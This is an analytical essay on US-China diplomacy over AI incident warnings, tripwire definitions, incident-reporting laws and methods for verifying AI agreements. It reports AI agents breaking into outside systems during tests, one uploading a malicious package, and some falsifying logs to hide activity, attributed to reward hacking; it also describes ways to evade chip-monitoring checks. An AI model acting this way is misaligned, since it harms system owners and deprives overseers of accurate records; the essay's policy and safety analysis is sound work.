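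Mazarr's remedy depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects, so that no single advance gives one side control. If recursive self-improvement did produce a sudden leap, a well-protected leader would be harder to stop, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Crossing that line would be easier to observe, and states would have more time to respond, but the restrictions would also delay many useful applications of AI. States would have to accept a sure economic loss to avoid a danger they might not believe in.

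### What states have done so far

American controls on computer chips are the best test so far of how a great power reacts when a rival tries to hold back its AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in each of the next two years. Shortly before the first controls, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan had said the country needed to keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies, so Beijing had good reason to expect more restrictions.

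China responded with economic measures. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the following May it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from the American company Micron. Later in 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. China banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced further controls. In October 2025, after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, which many industries need. The two governments then agreed to suspend these latest measures.

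China's retaliation became more severe as the controls accumulated, which fits the view that states respond to what a loss may lead to. China never used force, which is what one would expect if Beijing considered the controls a limited setback. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker American chips that Washington still let them buy. If Beijing had thought the next few months of AI research would decide its survival, it would probably have taken every chip it could get. It seems to have cared more about ending its dependence on American suppliers.

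Studies of Chinese thinking support the same conclusion. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage, and that they consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as the power of the best systems.

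Even so, China's restraint is only weak evidence against the survival view. The chip controls set no deadline like the one the 1941 oil embargo set for Japan's navy, and China was still only months behind in 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja would not expect an attack until a recursion threatened to turn a small gap into a decisive one. MIRI asks why states have not gone beyond export controls if they already see the danger. They may not see it, or they may be waiting, but it would be hard to tell which from outside. Covert sabotage might also leave no public trace.

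States have also attacked AI-related targets for other reasons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes show that data centres can become targets in a war, but there is little sign that Iran meant to slow American AI research. It was also hitting many other civilian targets, and Amazon's Gulf sites sell computing services to businesses and governments across the region. Setting back an American AI project would not have relieved the immediate danger to Iran's regime. The Gulf states had been trying to attract AI companies, so Iran may have wanted to hurt their economies and make them press Washington to stop. In 2025 Mueller had noted that a state might attack a rival's AI industry for coercion or economic damage in a war that began over something else.

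Part of the danger that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would exist whichever country was ahead, because an AI system that escaped its makers' control could threaten everyone. Fearon's argument does not cover this danger, because the threat of nuclear retaliation cannot deter an accident. If Chinese leaders fear such an accident, they could have a reason to sabotage a reckless American project even if they thought American intentions were peaceful. But they would have the same reason to restrain their own companies, and attacking the United States would not do that. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the competition and finds that shared risks of this kind could create conditions for cooperation. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a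 channel for further talks.

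## Can states state a tripwire for AI incidents?

In September 2026, four months after Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel on AI, the two governments announced an agreement to create a line of communication for AI incidents, but they did not define an incident. The more a state stands to lose by reporting an incident, the harder it will be to agree on a definition, so agreement depends heavily on what happens after a report.

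### A warning or a penalty

If an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its operator's control, a tripwire could require the state responsible to warn its rival, or it could entitle the rival to impose a penalty, such as sanctions, sabotage or an attack on a data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states threaten penalties.

Warnings are easier to agree on than penalties because a mistaken warning does little damage, while a mistaken penalty could start a conflict. Before agreeing to penalties, both states would want exact wording, a standard of proof and a say in who judges the evidence. A warning can also protect the state that gives it. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for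 giving notice, so one of them could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Suppose that one state's AI system accidentally disables a hospital network in another. If the victim traces the system to the first state without having been warned, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will retaliate as if it had been attacked, which would mean a loss of 100 for the first state. A warning reduces that chance to 2 per cent but brings a certain loss of 5 through embarrassment and revealed secrets. The expected loss from warning is therefore 7, while the expected loss from silence is 10 if the victim finds out and nothing if it does not. The first state does better to warn if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 70 per cent. The table shows how a penalty of 10 would change this.

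| What the agreement punishes | Cost of warning | Cost of silence, if discovered | Chance of discovery above which the state warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| The accident, reported or not | 17 | 20 | 85% |
| Only hiding the accident | 7 | 20 | 35% |

An agreement that punished accidents would make states less willing to admit to them. It might still be worthwhile if it led them to prevent more accidents, a possibility the example leaves out. Punishing only concealment would encourage warnings, but the victim would need a way to discover what its rival had hidden. Aviation offers a model for handling honest reports. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

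### The September agreement

The American text is the White House's summary of Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The next exchange of views was due "by November 2026".

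The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost the same as the American one, but it uses "AI" instead of "SI" and places the next exchange "in November 2026". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it in its own text. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it could cause trouble if one government decided that a failure in an ordinary AI system was not an incident involving super intelligence and so did not need reporting.

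Neither text defines an incident, names the officials who will staff the channel, gives a date for opening it, or sets a deadline for sending a warning. EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements still did not explain what either side should do after receiving a warning.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site. He later described the channel as a way for each government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. That would leave unclear who should give the warning if criminals in a third country misused a model that anyone could download. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign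 minister, Wang Yi, instead emphasised using the dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI.

Trump made clear that he would not accept anything more restrictive than a duty to warn. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports him saying that the United States would not slow down and that he did not want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead. A duty to warn is compatible with that position, because a government can report an accident without slowing its research.

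The channel could still work despite its lack of detail. Washington and Moscow agreed only that their 1963 hotline was for emergencies, and they did not list events that would oblige them to use it until 1971. But a channel without obligations may go unused when relations are bad. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. In September 2026 the US and Chinese armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

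### The Shenzhen meeting

On 11 November 2026, Bessent said he hoped to use a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen to build the warning channel and exchange standards for testing AI models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). But on 16 November, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Trump and Xi met again during the summit on 19 November.

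In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* promised greater cooperation on AI. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

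Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The two governments would still have to decide which operations it covers and how much human involvement is enough. Without those details, neither state could tell whether the other had broken the agreement.

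United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that the governments confirmed 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese publication Caixin that the next subject worth discussing was what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had also put pre-release checks on the American agenda. Such checks might prevent some incidents, but the governments would still need a rule for when to use the channel.

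### Four kinds of trigger

An AI tripwire could depend on the harm done, the type of event, what a model can do, or how much computing power its developer used. Each criterion has weaknesses that a state could exploit, much as challengers exploit gaps in red lines.

| Trigger | Example | When it applies | How a state could sidestep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | After the damage | Dispute the cause, or count related incidents separately |
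| Type of event | An AI agent enters a computer system without permission | During the event, or once someone notices | Say that a person directed the agent, or that it had permission |
| Model capability | A model can break into well-defended systems without human help | When a test reveals the ability | Avoid the test, or stop just short of the line |
| Computing power | Training takes more than 10^26 operations | During training, before the model is in use | Train just below the line, or use more efficient methods |

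Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects Washington and Beijing to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His example in VOA is an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Governments would struggle to justify keeping quiet about such an event, but the threshold would have to be fairly low to include it. A hospital could close for days without meeting the thresholds in California's law on advanced AI, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A threshold based on harm also means that the warning comes only after the damage has begun, when the victim may already be planning its response.

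Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggests making the trigger an event in which an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Such a trigger could bring a warning before anyone was hurt. But automated programs probe websites constantly, so the states would have to exclude trivial cases or the channel would fill with reports that nobody read. Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects the work to need dedicated technical staff.

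Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that ordered an attack would not announce it over the channel, although it might use the channel to deny responsibility for someone else's attack. Sisson thinks both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The victim might be the only government that knew of such an incident, and reporting it would mean admitting a dangerous weakness to its rival.

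A capability trigger could give much earlier notice. Several AI companies already have such thresholds in their safety policies, such as a model being able to substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. But a developer chooses which tests to run and when, and a model may become more capable after the test if someone gives it better tools. A state would also reveal to its rival what its best systems can do, which is much more sensitive than admitting an accident.

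Computing power is easier to express as a number. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a rule that Trump revoked in January 2025. If 100,000 chips each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would pass that threshold in about 29 days. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train this year would take 4 × 10^25 next year, and its developer would not have to report it. The threshold would have to fall every year to cover the same ability, and it would eventually cover many harmless models too.

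Computing power and capability are therefore better for deciding which projects deserve attention than for deciding when to send an urgent warning. The best trigger for a warning is probably a type of event, provided that the states list only a few serious types.

### Testing triggers on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out which incidents a set of triggers would catch. They devised eight criteria and applied them, step by step, to ten cases:

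1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. The incident is of a type that needs immediate escalation whether or not harm has followed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or loss of control by its developer.
4. It shares a root cause with other recent incidents, in which case assessors judge them together.
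5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm, at one of the top two levels of a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. It has caused permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness which other systems or countries share.

"Escalate" here means seeking international coordination, not using more force. An "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and assessors discard the remaining cases.

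| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Cyber-espionage by hackers linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised fake images made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
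| Discard (3) | An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin; the Israeli army's reported use of AI to identify targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The discarded cases had different problems. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in the ricin plot. In the school shooting, AI might have helped detect the danger but had not caused it. The Israeli case fell under a military exclusion, which Gomez and colleagues took from existing law but did not recommend. An American-Chinese channel with the same exclusion would miss the accidents that either side is most likely to mistake for an attack.

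The fake images and the psychological harm qualified for escalation only because the criteria allowed assessors to group many small incidents. Neither case reached the fourth level of severity in any single category of harm when Gomez and colleagues applied the scale's numerical definitions, so escalating them required a judgement that several moderate harms together were severe. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. They also designed the criteria and chose the cases, so five escalations out of ten does not measure how many incidents such a system would detect.

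They found four faults in the design of current rules, including the European Union's AI Act and the California law:

- **Waiting for harm.** Under the California law, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may see the theft but never learn what the thief did next.
- **Judging each incident alone.** At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which might look like a modest harm. European financial rules, by contrast, require firms to combine computer failures with the same root cause.
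- **Thresholds that nobody can apply.** The EU law covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but a developer cannot easily read such a breach from its data. California's numbers are clear but miss moderate harm. The financial rules use several smaller measures, including more than 100,000 affected clients or a failure lasting over 24 hours.
- **Looking only for events.** OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week who use ChatGPT show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem has no clear beginning, so Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal rise in its rate.

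The most damaging flaws in a channel between rivals would be waiting for harm and using thresholds that nobody can apply. A state that waited for proof of harm could lose the chance to explain an accident before its rival reacted. An urgent channel could leave out gradual harm to chatbot users, which may be serious for regulators but which neither government is likely to mistake for an attack.

Gomez and colleagues also left intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. That would help in a crisis, because a state that first had to decide whether its own system had acted by accident or under someone's orders might send its warning too late.

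### How other agreements oblige states to warn

States have accepted duties to warn in other fields, including one between nuclear-armed rivals.

| Agreement | What a state must report | How quickly | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war | Immediately | The other superpower |
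| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, 1986 | An accident at a reactor or other civilian or military nuclear facility that releases, or may release, dangerous radiation across a border | "Forthwith" | States that may suffer, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, and other events that meet set tests | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | The World Health Organization (WHO) |

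The 1971 agreement is the closest parallel because the danger of misunderstanding triggers it, even if no one has been harmed. It also requires a state to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI channel could require a state that detects a strange intrusion to ask its rival about it before responding. The superpowers set no penalty for accidents and created no inspections to enforce the duty to report.

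Governments adopted the 1986 convention within five months of the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had not publicly acknowledged until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. The convention requires a state to report an accident's nature, time and location, and to keep a contact point available at all hours. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may do so voluntarily. This exemption probably made the convention easier for nuclear powers to accept, and an AI agreement might need a similar compromise over military systems. Unlike the 1971 agreement, however, an agreement with that compromise would leave out much of what the two rivals most need to tell each other.

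The WHO's list, on which Gomez and colleagues modelled their third criterion, removes most of the room for judgement. A health ministry that confirms one case of smallpox must report it without first estimating how far the disease might spread. For an unfamiliar disease, officials consider whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it may spread internationally and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must report it if at least two of the answers are yes.

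Covid-19 showed the limits of such a duty. The WHO's office in China learned of the first cluster of cases on 31 December 2019 from a statement on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The disease was new, so it was not on the list, and reporting it depended on local and national officials applying the broader test promptly. An AI list would have the same weakness, because the most worrying incident may be one that nobody thought to include. There would also be no outside body like the WHO to ask about rumours, unless the two governments created one.

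### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the American AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

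Suppose that the United States and China had already agreed on all four kinds of trigger, using the examples given earlier.

| Trigger | Would it have applied? | When? | What would Beijing have learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Almost certainly not, as no known damage came near the threshold | Never | Nothing |
| Type of event | Yes, if the systems were in either country | At the break-in, though a warning would have to wait until Anthropic noticed | That an accident had occurred |
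| Model capability | Probably, if the tests showed that the model could break in without help | When the results arrived, perhaps before the break-in | That the model was dangerous, but not that it had got out |
| Computing power | Very probably for the largest models | During training, months earlier | That a large model existed |

Only Triolo's trigger would have produced a warning about the break-ins themselves. The warning's value would have depended on how soon Anthropic noticed the break-ins and told the US government, because Beijing could read about them without a special channel once the company published its account.

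A warning would have mattered most if one of the systems had been Chinese. Security staff in China would have seen a skilled intrusion from an American company's computers and had little reason to think it was a test. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had already used Claude Code for espionage, so officials in both countries knew that an intrusion by an AI agent could be deliberate. A short message could have given the time, the systems affected and whether the intrusion had stopped, without revealing how the model got in. It would have made it easier to believe that the intrusion was an accident.

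The criteria of Gomez and colleagues do not clearly classify an incident in which a model leaves its test environment through a configuration error. If the model counts as out of its developer's control, the incident needs immediate escalation. If the developer could have shut the model down at any moment, the incident may be only a near miss, which calls for an alert. An agreement that used the phrase "loss of control" without defining it would leave this choice to the government with the most reason to play the incident down.

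Two incidents with OpenAI's models show other gaps. VOA cites a Reuters report that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with these models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger would cover the break-in if the computers were in the United States or China, but a developer that relied on the logs might not have known it had anything to report.

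In June 2026 an OpenAI model also entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records. Triolo's trigger would not have applied because the target was in neither the United States nor China, although Australia could have mistaken the intrusion for Chinese espionage. The 1986 convention avoids this gap by requiring a state to notify any country that an accident may affect.

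## Can a state verify that an AI tripwire has been crossed?

A government can warn a rival about an AI incident only if it knows one has happened. It usually depends on the company responsible to tell it, and the company may not know either. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. If Washington had already promised to tell Beijing about every such break-in, it could have broken that promise several times without realising.

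### Who holds the evidence

What a rival would have to check depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | What someone must observe | Who holds the evidence | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Deaths, injuries or damage, and AI's part in causing them | The victim for the harm, the developer for AI's part | Use its own records if the harm is on its territory, and otherwise news and intelligence |
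| Type of event | An AI agent entering a system without permission | The victim's network records and the developer's logs | Compare the two sets of records |
| Model capability | Test results for the model that the company actually uses | The developer, and any outside tester | Run agreed tests on a model whose identity it can confirm |
| Computing power | The number of chips, how long they ran and what they did | The developer, the data centre's owner and the chip maker | Count the chips and account for their use |

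Capability is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to judge. In China, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety-test results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately. Even full results would not help a rival that could not confirm which model a company had tested.

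### What companies must tell their governments

California, New York and China all set deadlines for reporting incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that New York will allow 72 hours from when the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. A company therefore cannot gain much time by delaying its conclusion. China has no equivalent law for advanced AI, but Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* describes much shorter deadlines for cybersecurity incidents.

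| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2025 |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for bodies tied to the central state, 4 for others |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What counts | Catastrophic harm, loss of control that kills or injures, or dangerous deception by a model | Almost the same | Harm to networks or data that affects China's state, society or economy |
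| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator | Regulators, and in some cases the police |

The laws' definitions of a reportable incident matter more than their reporting deadlines. In both American states, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can be reportable without any injury, but only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and California excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. The known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests and apparently injured nobody, so developers would probably not have had to report most of them under either law.

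OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. It wants the law to require developers to watch for serious incidents while they train and test models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that go further. They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testers would give the government some evidence that does not come from the developer.

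The Chinese rules have a different gap. If a Chinese AI agent damaged only an American hospital, its developer might have no duty to report it, because the harm would not be to China. A Chinese guide on generative AI emergencies, described in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, tells companies to report some incidents immediately, such as those that affect more than 10,000 users. But its examples are large data leaks and serious violations of "core socialist values", which have little to do with an AI system escaping control. Chinese rules issued in May 2026 begin to address that danger by naming "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

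A company's report must also reach the national government before that government can use the US-China channel. In China, an ordinary company has four hours to tell the provincial regulator about a major incident, and the provincial regulator has one hour to tell the national one. California may pass a report to the federal government but does not have to, so officials in Washington might not learn of an incident reported there.

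Neither California's nor China's reporting system lets a foreign government see the original report. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that China also requires no public disclosure. Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access and sometimes crashed the company's own systems, but Colville found no paper disclosing an incident in an outsider's systems. There may have been no such incidents, but an American official could not confirm that from the papers.

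*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence while giving public bodies the power to check. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. A rival government has no such power over foreign companies, so it would need another way to check their claims.

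### Checking what a rival declares

Two surveys examine how states could verify that an AI tripwire has been crossed. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for MIRI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, mostly at RAND, wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In both, a state first declares its AI chips and how it uses them, and its rival then has to check that the declaration is true and complete.

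| Method | How it works | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A state lists its chips and large training projects | Available now | A state can lie or leave things out |
| Inspections | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Available now, if the host state agrees | A count does not show what the chips are doing |
| Location checks | A chip answers signals from servers around the world | Needs more secure chips | Someone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
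| Records kept by chips | Security features log traces of each chip's work | Some features are common, but a full system needs more research | The rival must trust the chip's supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Suitable devices still need development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
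| Power sensors | Meters help to estimate total use, and a verifier re-runs part of the declared work | Technical problems remain | Both sides must trust the computers that re-run the work |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees reveal violations | Available soon | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Available now | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

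A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can make it seem closer only by having a device nearer the server answer with the chip's stolen key.

Scher and Thiergart think it is better to track chips than to search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a state could spread one project across many sites. Once a verifier has located the chips, it must also account for their use, and even a small gap can matter if it lasts. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and that the verifier can explain 97 per cent of their use. The other 3 per cent comes to about 3.1 × 10^23 operations a month. If an agreement banned training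 above 10^24 operations, the unexplained use could exceed that limit in just over three months.

One way around this is to make the chips unsuitable for large training projects. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code running on it.

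Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people, and think each could eventually verify an agreement by itself. They expect that determined states could evade the hardware checks until research has advanced considerably. The methods based on people are closer to ready, but the law gives them little support. California's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only if they tell American authorities or certain colleagues, so these protections would not cover an employee who talks to a Chinese inspector. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. According to Colville, many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy.

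The hardware methods were also designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but an AI agent can break into a hospital with far fewer. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. Inspectors in large data centres would see nothing unusual during such an attack. The methods are therefore much better at verifying computing thresholds than the break-ins for which a quick warning would be most useful.

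### Computing thresholds and better training methods

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 relies heavily on computing thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce these rules:

- States would ban training that uses more than 10^24 operations.
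- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller training projects would need neither.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

MIRI's ban sets a strict limit of 10^24 training operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. California and New York apply their reporting laws only to models above 10^26 operations, 100 times MIRI's limit.

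The chip limit is meant to stop anyone from reaching the banned amount of computing in secret. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this decline affects a model that would have needed exactly 10^24 operations when the treaty began.

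| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed for the same ability | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 18 days |

After just over four years, someone could train the same model in under three weeks on unmonitored chips, without needing approval. Progress could also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

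The coalition could lower its thresholds every year, but it would also have to lower the number of chips that people could keep unmonitored. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore also propose restricting research on better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But a new training method can be an idea in one person's head, which is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips. The thresholds would then depend on interviews and whistleblowing, whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues consider unclear.

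### The arms-control dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states would accept inspections thorough enough to work. They argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI systems look almost the same, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to know what it is for. AI is also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so the inspector will learn about much more than the system itself.

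Nuclear inspections are easier for states to accept than AI inspections because a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks and aircraft. An AI inspector might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using a model, any of which could expose a military weakness or a trade secret. If a state kept these hidden, the inspector could miss a violation. Vaynman and Volpe think states will therefore prefer to compete, even if they would all gain from restraint.

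One proposal is for leading states and companies to form a cartel to make military AI easier to recognise, for example by running it on separate hardware or giving it a marker that outsiders can check. Rockets offer a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed their long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, which also made them easy to tell apart from launchers. But the superpowers had a military reason to use silos, whereas a state that wanted to hide a military AI system would have a reason to leave the marker off.

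Baker and colleagues propose a more direct method, checking the hardware without revealing the model. The developer's chips would keep a protected record of their work. A device that both states had examined would compare this record with the developer's declaration, and the inspector would learn only whether the two matched or whether training had stayed below a limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a secure processor sits next to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one such system in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

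Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a determined government. Each state would also worry that the other had hidden something in the device to steal its models. Vaynman and Volpe are therefore right about most inspections that states could carry out today, but they go too far in calling the barriers insurmountable.

Their argument also applies much more strongly to limits on military AI than to tripwires. An inspector doesn't need to know what a model is for to check whether its training exceeded 10^24 operations. A duty to warn about a break-in requires even less access, since the victim already has records of its own network activity.

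### Accident or attack

Those records seldom show whether anyone ordered the break-in. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, notes that a state could not bomb American AI facilities anonymously but might hide a cyberattack or sabotage. Threats of retaliation do little to deter a state that expects to remain hidden. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

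An investigator has to establish where an intrusion came from, which model carried it out and whether a person directed it. The victim can make progress on the first two. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in itself, using a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. But if anyone can download the attacking model, identifying it does not show who was responsible.

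The developer usually has the information needed to answer the third question, because it knows what instructions it gave the agent and how it set up the test. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in largely on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well on a task. A break-in ordered by an intelligence agency could have looked much the same to the victim.

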